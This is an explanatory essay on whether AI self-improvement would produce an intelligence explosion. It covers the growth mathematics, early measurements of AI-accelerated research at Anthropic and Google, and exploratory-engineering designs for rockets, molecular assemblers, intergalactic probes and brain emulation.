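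For example, suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If each round doubles ability, ability becomes infinite at the end of the second year. The same would happen if each round added a fixed small amount, because there are infinitely many rounds.

If no round can take less than a month, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. After 24 months the AI has completed only five rounds, and its ability is 32 times its starting level. From then on its ability doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, which is ordinary exponential growth without the asymptote.

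Rounds can also shrink towards zero too slowly for an explosion. If the $n$th round takes $12/n$ months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, and their total length has no limit. Five years would contain 82 rounds and ten years about 12,000, but no finite period would contain infinitely many.

The generation time matters a great deal even when there is no asymptote. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given the same average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per generation would have been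 the same, but Fermi would have had no time to react. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence that intelligence grows like a chain reaction.

### How short can a round get?

The most obvious obstacle to very short rounds is training, which can take three months or more for a leading model. Suppose a round has three months of training and nine months of other research. If the researchers become 20 times faster but training doesn't, the round still takes about three and a half months. Infinitely fast researchers would save only another two weeks.

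Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms could progressively shorten training runs and experiments. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time or a more capable one in the same time. To keep shortening its development rounds, it has to give up some of the improvement in each new model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, and that checking improvements may take more resources over time.

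Developers can avoid some of the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. They would still have to wait for experiments, and for new factories if the loop depended on better chips. No one knows how short software rounds could get, but Ord thinks there is very likely a limit.

The same reasoning applies to factories that copy themselves. If each factory makes one copy every six weeks, the number of factories grows exponentially. If each makes ten copies every six weeks and nothing runs out, there are more than 200 million factories after 48 weeks, which is still a finite number. To reach an asymptote, the copying time would have to keep shrinking, for example by halving from six weeks to three and then to a week and a half. The factories would then have to complete infinitely many rounds within 12 weeks, even though every round involves moving materials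 and assembling machines.

### Must a closed loop fizzle or explode?

Yudkowsky's claim that self-improving AI would either stall or take off is a claim about $r$. In his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he called the narrow path between these outcomes the soft takeoff keyhole.

The economists' equation partly supports him. Steady exponential growth requires $r$ to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge. But if $r is slightly above or below 1, growth may take a long time to look different from exponential. If $r$ is 0.9 or 1.1, ability has to rise about a thousandfold before the doubling time changes by a factor of two. If the first doubling takes a year, growth looks roughly exponential for seven or more years.

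Progress can also continue when $r$ is below 1. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) adapts a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth of intelligence depends on the effort put into improving a system and the system's resistance to improvement. If the resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a constant amount per year, as in the equation when $r = 0$. A system that improved like this could eventually become far more capable than people without an explosion.

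Ord's result adds another case between the two. If each round brings the same percentage gain, and the rounds get shorter until they reach a minimum length, growth accelerates for a while and then becomes exponential. This doesn't require tuning the length of each round. The minimum length rules out the asymptote, but growth would remain faster than exponential if the percentage gain kept rising, and would slow down if it kept falling.

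Under the 2008 post, a reader named Phil Goetz objected that Yudkowsky couldn't both reject the middle course and deny that any mathematics could predict the path. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without predicting where the asteroid will go. He restated his claim that human timescales are a tiny part of all possible timescales, so an AI would probably improve either too slowly for people to notice or too fast for them to follow.

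The keyhole argument would be a good one if the speed of self-improvement were drawn at random from all physically possible speeds. Goetz answered that an AI starts out tied to human timescales, because people do the early work of improving it and the human economy makes its parts. Training runs and chip factories are examples of such ties. They may weaken as AI takes over more of the work, but they make a period of growth at a pace people can follow much more likely than the keyhole argument suggests.

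In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky added a third case between the fizzle and the explosion: an "intelligence combustion", in which the world economy speeds up gradually as AI does more of its work. He roughly attributed this view to Hanson, but argued for the explosion himself.

### Why nobody expects infinity

Even in 2008 Yudkowsky denied that he was predicting literal infinity. He expected physics to limit how much hardware anyone could assemble and what that hardware could do, but thought those limits might be far above human intelligence. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes ability will become infinite. A vertical asymptote at a particular date is a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then.

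Many things could make growth level off. A system might exhaust the possible improvements to silicon chips or neural networks, or run out of data about some subject. The growth of an animal population similarly levels off when food becomes scarce.

A few measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails at one task in a hundred averages about 100 tasks per failure. At one failure in a thousand, it averages about 1,000. If it stops failing, the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 99.9 per cent to 100 per cent on one kind of task.

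Modellers therefore ask how much progress an explosion would produce before it ended. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60 per cent that one would compress more than three years of total AI progress, from compute and software together, into less than a year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. If software accounts for half of the total, a constant 20-fold speed-up in software research would also produce ten years of progress in a year, without any further acceleration. To sustain that pace, the AI researchers would have to improve quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

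## What have the first measurements of AI-assisted research shown?

The figures for AutomatedCorp describe AI systems that can do all of a researcher's work. Nobody had such systems by the end of 2026, but AI companies had systems that helped people with research, and several groups had tried to measure how much these systems helped.

### A trial with experienced programmers

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests advanced AI models, ran the best-known early trial. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed 246 repairs and improvements they wanted to make anyway, and METR randomly chose which of these tasks they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks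 took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI.

The programmers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 per cent. The slowdown, now out of date, came from using the tools of early 2025 on code the programmers knew so well that AI had little to add. Their misjudgement still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

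METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who came back from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less, though either figure could be due to chance. METR didn't trust these results, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the real time saving was probably larger.

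A third design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an existing model extra training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This pilot used a single task and measured the gain from one model to the next. The gain over working without AI could be much larger.

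### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess whether the whole company was developing AI faster, which a trial of one task can't show. It published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

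The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

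The acceleration is harder to see in public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that their results could be read as one sudden jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make this interpretation much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had contributed to the early rise in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training by themselves, and researchers saw only "signs of life". So the acceleration that AI did cause came mostly from people working with AI.

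Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The public version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, so readers have to take the 80 per cent judgement on trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on such companies for access. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution.

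In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in July.

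The index is also limited because it covers mainly tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has a similar difficulty, as the research skills of public models become harder to measure when the models improve.

### How much faster are the researchers?

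If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster they must be. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it has to be three times as fast as before for the overall rate to double, since half of three plus half of one is two. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the doubling itself.

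Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, which gives the square-root formula from the comparison of the three companies. A twofold gain then needs four times as much labour, and a threefold gain needs nine times. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep speeding up to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work as if they had about ten days for each calendar day.

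This result depends heavily on the formula. If labour has an exponent of one-third, as spending on researchers and chips suggests, the range becomes 8 to 27 instead of 4 to 9. With the harmonic mean and no change in experimental compute, even unlimited labour could at most double algorithmic progress. METR's estimate is therefore evidence against very tight compute bottlenecks, provided Anthropic didn't also start giving its researchers chips at a faster rate.

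Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}.$$

If only labour increases, it has to rise about 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If research compute rises at the same rate as labour, a 2.5-fold increase in both is enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than 50 per cent of the acceleration. METR found that training compute wasn't responsible, but this doesn't rule out a contribution from the compute used for experiments, which is separate.

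The part of Anthropic's gain that came from additional experiments would not carry over to AutomatedCorp, which has a fixed supply of chips. This is true even if AI deserves some credit for Anthropic's extra chips, as it would if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers faster.

Anthropic's staff estimate that its internal models speed them up about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. The agreement would be more convincing if people were better at judging how much AI speeds them up. The programmers in the 2025 trial didn't know whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR gave the company's staff survey little weight because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

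Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but it doesn't show how much AI sped up coding. In an analysis that METR published in July 2026, Thomas Kwa considers two explanations for the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reported. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, while researchers spent most of the time they saved on other work. Or it may have made coding only moderately faster, and extra code was so useful that researchers chose to produce much more of it.

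Kwa models a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and who needs a fixed amount of code for each piece of research. If coding became instant, the researcher could do twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that either researchers have found new uses for code or much of it is wasted. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

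### Google's steady curve

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came to a very different conclusion about itself in Google's October 2026 report on its new model, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that the laboratory's AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

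But a few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasized recursive self-improvement, calling it a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His interview was reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so AI could be contributing a great deal to progress even though the curve looks unchanged. The laboratory may also have sped up after it took its measurements. Still, a company's measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, because each release might be a smaller improvement.

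Google and Anthropic measured themselves with different indexes, so their results are hard to compare. Anthropic may really have sped up more, perhaps because it uses AI differently, or one of the indexes may be misleading. Google's result does show that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing how fast the company's models improve.

### Are AI researchers as good as the best people?

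Greenblatt assumed that every AI researcher at AutomatedCorp would be as good as the best 100 people in the field. Two studies from August 2026 tested parts of this assumption, with opposite results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They succeeded, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

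The agents could measure all ten failures. An agent with a reliable score can try many methods and keep whatever works, even if it doesn't know beforehand which are promising. Much research has no such score, and someone has to decide whether a project is worth starting.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which one in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models and found that OpenAI's latest model scored below chance and two others scored about at chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

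The newer models are much better programmers than the older ones, but there is no sign in these scores that their judgement has improved too. There are too few pairs to conclude that it has got worse. The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since even people match them only about three-quarters of the time.

Poor judgement would hurt AutomatedCorp more than it hurts the agents in the first study. Experiments on small models take little compute, so the agents could make up for bad guesses with more attempts. AutomatedCorp has 50 years of thinking time but only one year's supply of compute. If its researchers can't tell which large experiments are worth running, they will waste that compute, and more thinking time would help only if it improved their choices.

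### The last tenth of the work

A company whose AI already writes most of its code need not be close to the 20-fold speed-up predicted for full automation, so a doubling, or no change at all, would not show that the prediction is wrong.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days' worth still takes people ten days, so the project goes ten times faster. No improvement to the AI's speed at its own share of the work can raise that figure. In general, if AI does a share $f$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

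$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit from human labour |

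In the last column, raising AI's share of the work from zero to 90 per cent makes the project ten times faster, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent makes it ten times faster again. Most of the change in speed can therefore come at the end, after a long period in which AI's share grows but the pace rises only moderately.

The arithmetic also helps to explain Google's result. If all changes to its code took equal effort, and AI made 12 per cent of them instantly without human help while people made the rest at their old speed, programming would go only 14 per cent faster. The research as a whole would gain even less. AI surely helps with many of the other changes too, so 14 per cent is too low, but the example shows how little a company may gain while people still have to take part in most of the work.

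Someone can therefore expect a small gain now and a much larger one later without contradiction. Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp was a speedup of 20 times, but he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

None of this is evidence that AI will ever do the last tenth of the work. Researchers may still be doing that part themselves because it is the hardest to automate. Judging which projects deserve attention is a plausible example. Even if AI could do all of the work, chips and training runs would still limit AutomatedCorp.

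### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed partly because they had different ideas about how automation proceeds.

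In one scenario, AI does a growing share of the work, each gain brings the next one sooner, and the remaining bottlenecks soon disappear. A second starts the same way, but the extra research produces too little to sustain the process, and progress levels off. In a third, which the workshop named after Amdahl's law, AI remains unable to do some tasks, and these limit overall progress. In the fourth, an "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

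A doubling at Anthropic is compatible with all four pictures. On the first, it is an early stage of an explosion. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On the third, Anthropic may not get much more than a doubling until AI can do the remaining tasks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the following year. This finding counts somewhat against the third picture, but Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks that METR examined.

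New evidence may not settle such disputes, because each side can explain away what doesn't fit. The workshop's example was the trouble AI models had at the time with using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software that someone would soon improve. When AI takes over another set of tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

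Some evidence can still help decide between the two views, because it would be much more surprising on one than on the other. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether AI can finish tasks that take people months, handle messy work without a clear measure of success, and keep learning on the job. They also arrange research skills as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no tests for the top two rungs. *TASTE* now fills a small part of that gap.

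Other indicators are visible only inside the companies. If a company gave more compute to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people, that would show that its managers trust AI's judgement. Hiring fewer junior engineers and more senior scientists would suggest that they expected AI to take over the engineering first. If researchers kept moving to new tasks as AI took over their old ones, that would support the expanding pie. A growing gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one would be a sign that outsiders were seeing less of what was happening.

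The public depends on companies to volunteer most of this information. Another drawback of the ladder is that its upper rungs may show little progress until shortly before AI reaches the top. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each lower rung to the next.

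## Can a design on paper show what a future technology could do?

However fast researchers become, they can build only what physics allows, so measuring their speed can't show which machines they would end up with. Some people study that question separately by designing a machine that nobody can make yet and calculating how well it would work. Drexler, the engineer who proposed assembling products from atoms, called this exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* contrasts it with ordinary engineering because its designs lead only to an understanding of what future manufacturers could produce, rather than to a product.

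The designer uses only well-understood physics, so that nothing in the design depends on a future discovery. Since nobody can build a prototype and find its faults, the safety margins have to be generous. A part that must bear one tonne might be made of a material that could bear ten, even if this makes the machine heavy and slow. The design can show only that such a machine could exist, not that anyone will build it by a certain date. Drexler calls his subject "the timeless implications of known physical law", a phrase Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias.

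A sound design shows that a machine is possible, so it sets a lower bound on what future technology could do. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler explains that the method reveals only a subset of what will be possible, and later engineers may well find something better. The lack of a design for a machine may just mean that nobody has thought hard enough about how to build it.

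### Rockets and satellites

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, supplied the standard example in 1903. A rocket moves forward by throwing material backward. If it has mass $m$ and throws out a little of that mass at speed $u$, the rest speeds up by a small amount $dv$, and the two momentums balance:

$$m\,dv = -u\,dm.$$

Adding up these small gains until the fuel runs out gives Tsiolkovsky's equation,

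$$v = u \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{v/u},$$

where $m_0$ is the mass of the fuelled rocket, $m_1$ is its mass when empty, and $v$ is the speed it reaches.

A rocket needs a speed of about 8 kilometres per second to stay in a low orbit. The exhaust from burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen leaves a rocket at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh $e^{8/4.4} \approx 6$ times as much as the empty one. An engineer can imagine a tank light enough for that, though it is demanding. Gunpowder exhaust travels at about 1 kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$. Each kilogram of empty rocket, including the casing, would have to carry about three tonnes of powder.

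The conclusion holds even with a large error in the inputs. Gravity and air resistance also slow a rocket. If they raise the requirement to 9.5 kilometres per second, the ratio for hydrogen rises to about 9, which a rocket can still achieve if it drops its empty tanks on the way. The ratio for gunpowder rises to more than 13,000.

Epoch AI points out that a rocket first reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. It burned alcohol instead of hydrogen, and it fell back to Earth without reaching orbit. The first satellite went into orbit in 1957 on a rocket that burned kerosene. Tsiolkovsky had shown that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, but his equation couldn't be used to predict who would pay for the rockets or when.

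The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed communication satellites in 1945, about 19 years before they worked as he described. A satellite takes longer to go round the Earth the further out it is. The distance $r$ from the Earth's centre at which one orbit takes a time $T$ is

$$r = \left(\frac{GMT^2}{4\pi^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the mass of the Earth. If $T$ is one day, $r$ is about 42,000 kilometres, or 36,000 kilometres above the ground. A satellite at that height over the equator keeps pace with the turning Earth and seems to hang still. Three of them, evenly spaced, can relay signals almost everywhere except near the poles.

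Clarke expected people to live on his satellites, because someone would have to replace the radio valves when they burned out. Transistors soon made the crews unnecessary. In an exploratory design, it is better to err this way, by assuming a technology harder than the one eventually used.

### Machines that place atoms

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke each needed only a few quantities that people could already measure, but Drexler's proposal is much harder to check. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build products by guiding other molecules into place. He worked out many of the engineering details in a second book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

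Biology was his main evidence. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular structures that build proteins one piece at a time, following instructions in the cell's genes. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* sets out the argument that evolution had to use soft materials and unplanned changes, so engineers with better materials and deliberate designs ought to do better.

Ribosomes prove that molecular machines are possible, but not that stiff ones would work as well. At this scale, neighbouring molecules constantly jolt every part of a machine, and proteins are flexible enough to make use of the jolts. A designer who wants tiny gears and arms has to show that they could withstand the jolting.

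Drexler also needed an enormous number of assemblers. Twelve grams of carbon contain about $6 \times 10^{23}$ atoms. One assembler arm that placed a million atoms a second would take 19 billion years to assemble them, while a thousand trillion arms would take ten minutes. Nobody could make that many arms one by one, so Drexler wanted assemblers that could make more assemblers.

Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, published two objections in 2001. The first was that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the place where a new bond forms, and these fingers would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms themselves. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to one would not come off at the right moment.

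Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule at the end of a tool and press it against the workpiece, and the two would react by ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. In letters the two published in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that this kind of chemistry cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his factories would need no liquid, because machinery would carry the molecules to one another. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together was not enough to make them react as intended.

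Drexler was right that the objection about fingers did not apply to his design. Researchers in Osaka weakened the objection about stickiness in 2003, when they used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others in, by mechanical force alone. But moving one atom of one element is very far from running a factory. Smalley's last point was the most important, because a general-purpose assembler needs many reactions that all work reliably under mechanical control, and Drexler could not demonstrate them.

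The Oxford Martin School compares the case for atomically precise manufacturing with the case for spaceflight in the early twentieth century. This comparison makes the case for Drexler's design look stronger than it is. Tsiolkovsky could look up how much energy a fuel contained, and he could have made up for a 20 per cent error by designing a bigger rocket. Increasing the size of an assembler wouldn't fix an essential reaction that has the wrong result. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible.

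### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, apply the same method to spreading to other galaxies. In their scenario, robots take the planet Mercury apart and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors power launchers that send small probes toward other galaxies. Each probe that arrives makes copies of itself from local material, and the copies spread to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that humanity could start such a project within decades.

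Faster probes can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. *Eternity in Six Hours* puts the number at 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent.

The six hours in the title are the time the Sun takes to emit enough energy to launch everything. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. In that time the Sun emits about $8 \times 10^{30}$ joules, or $7 \times 10^{22}$ joules for each of the 116 million galaxies. A kilogram moving at half the speed of light has $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ joules of kinetic energy, so with no losses this is enough to send about 5,000 tonnes to every galaxy.

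Most of what the launchers send has to be fuel, because a probe must brake when it arrives. At such speeds Tsiolkovsky's equation becomes

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \left(\frac{1+v/c}{1-v/c}\right)^{c/2u},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Suppose a fusion engine produces exhaust at 5 per cent of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, the probe has to set out with $3^{10} \approx 59{,}000$ times its empty mass. A probe of 30 grams, which Armstrong and Sandberg think might be enough, would weigh 1.8 tonnes with its fuel. One of 500 tonnes would weigh 30 million tonnes, and sending one to each galaxy would take about four years of the Sun's output.

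There is therefore enough energy, even if the probes are millions of times heavier than Armstrong and Sandberg hope. The engine is less certain, because a ratio of 59,000 is 20 times the one that ruled out gunpowder. Dropping empty tanks would help, and doubling the exhaust speed would cut the ratio to 243. The copying is the least certain part, and spare solar energy wouldn't help, because nobody has designed a 30-gram machine that can land on an unfamiliar rock and build an industry.

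### Copying a brain

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that works like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it didn't.

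Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. They divided the problem into scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a working model, and finding a computer able to run it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says this approach has clearer milestones than most AI forecasts, because scan resolution and simulation speed are measurable.

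Hanson built his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, on this technology. He had dismissed the idea of a theory that would suddenly make minds better, but an emulation doesn't need one. Engineers could copy a mind without understanding why it works, much as a person can copy a book in a language they can't read. The copies could then do almost any job, and factories could make computers to run more of them. From this, Hanson concluded that the economy would double every month or so. Most of the book uses ordinary economics to work out what this society would be like.

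By late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, scanning and simulation had reached these stages:

| Animal | Map of the brain's wiring | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, for about ten worms | About half | Reproduce some behaviour in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands | Predict brain responses in feeding and grooming |
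| Young zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About a million, or 1% | Detailed models of pieces of the brain |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% | Tiny regions, in patients | Full-sized runs with very simple neurons |

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first roundworm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100 per neuron. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

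A wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or fast those connections are or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Modellers have to guess or fit these values. One well-known model of the fly brain predicts some things correctly even though it gives every neuron identical properties and uses a single number, found by trial and error, to set the strength of all the connections.

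A model that behaves well can also easily fool people. The company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of the virtual insect walking. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues made a virtual fly walk with the wiring of a worm's brain. They had added a network that translated the worm's signals into leg movements, and it could be trained to produce a walk from almost any wiring. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that his company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

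The 2008 roadmap therefore has a gap that Tsiolkovsky's paper didn't have. Tsiolkovsky knew which quantities mattered, but neuroscientists don't yet know whether an emulation needs only neurons and their connections, or also the supporting cells, hormones and individual proteins. The usual way to handle such uncertainty is to allow a generous margin, which here would mean including all of these, but nobody can measure them throughout a brain. Researchers can use small animals to find out which details matter, by adding one at a time to a model and seeing whether it improves. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is probably a few decades away.

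### Adding AI workers to the design

None of these designs specifies who will do the work. Epoch AI's method would add this to exploratory engineering. Its three steps are to define a technology, state the assumptions about AI, and estimate the time or resources needed. The definition should be specific, such as a probe that lands near another star, copies itself from local material and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light, rather than just "interstellar travel". One possible assumption about AI is that each system can replace any remote worker while running on a single H100 chip.

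Binder's solar power system has roughly this form, but a map of a mouse brain is a simpler example. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging the brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years. People would then have to correct software's mistakes in tracing the neurons, which would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. At $100,000 a year per proofreader, that is 70,000 to 210,000 years of work.

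If a million AI systems could proofread as well and as fast as trained people, they would finish in four to eleven weeks. If they were 100 times faster, they would need less than a day. The microscopes would still take five years, so most of the project's time would be spent waiting for images instead of proofreading. Ten times as many microscopes would cut the wait to six months, but someone would have to build and run them.

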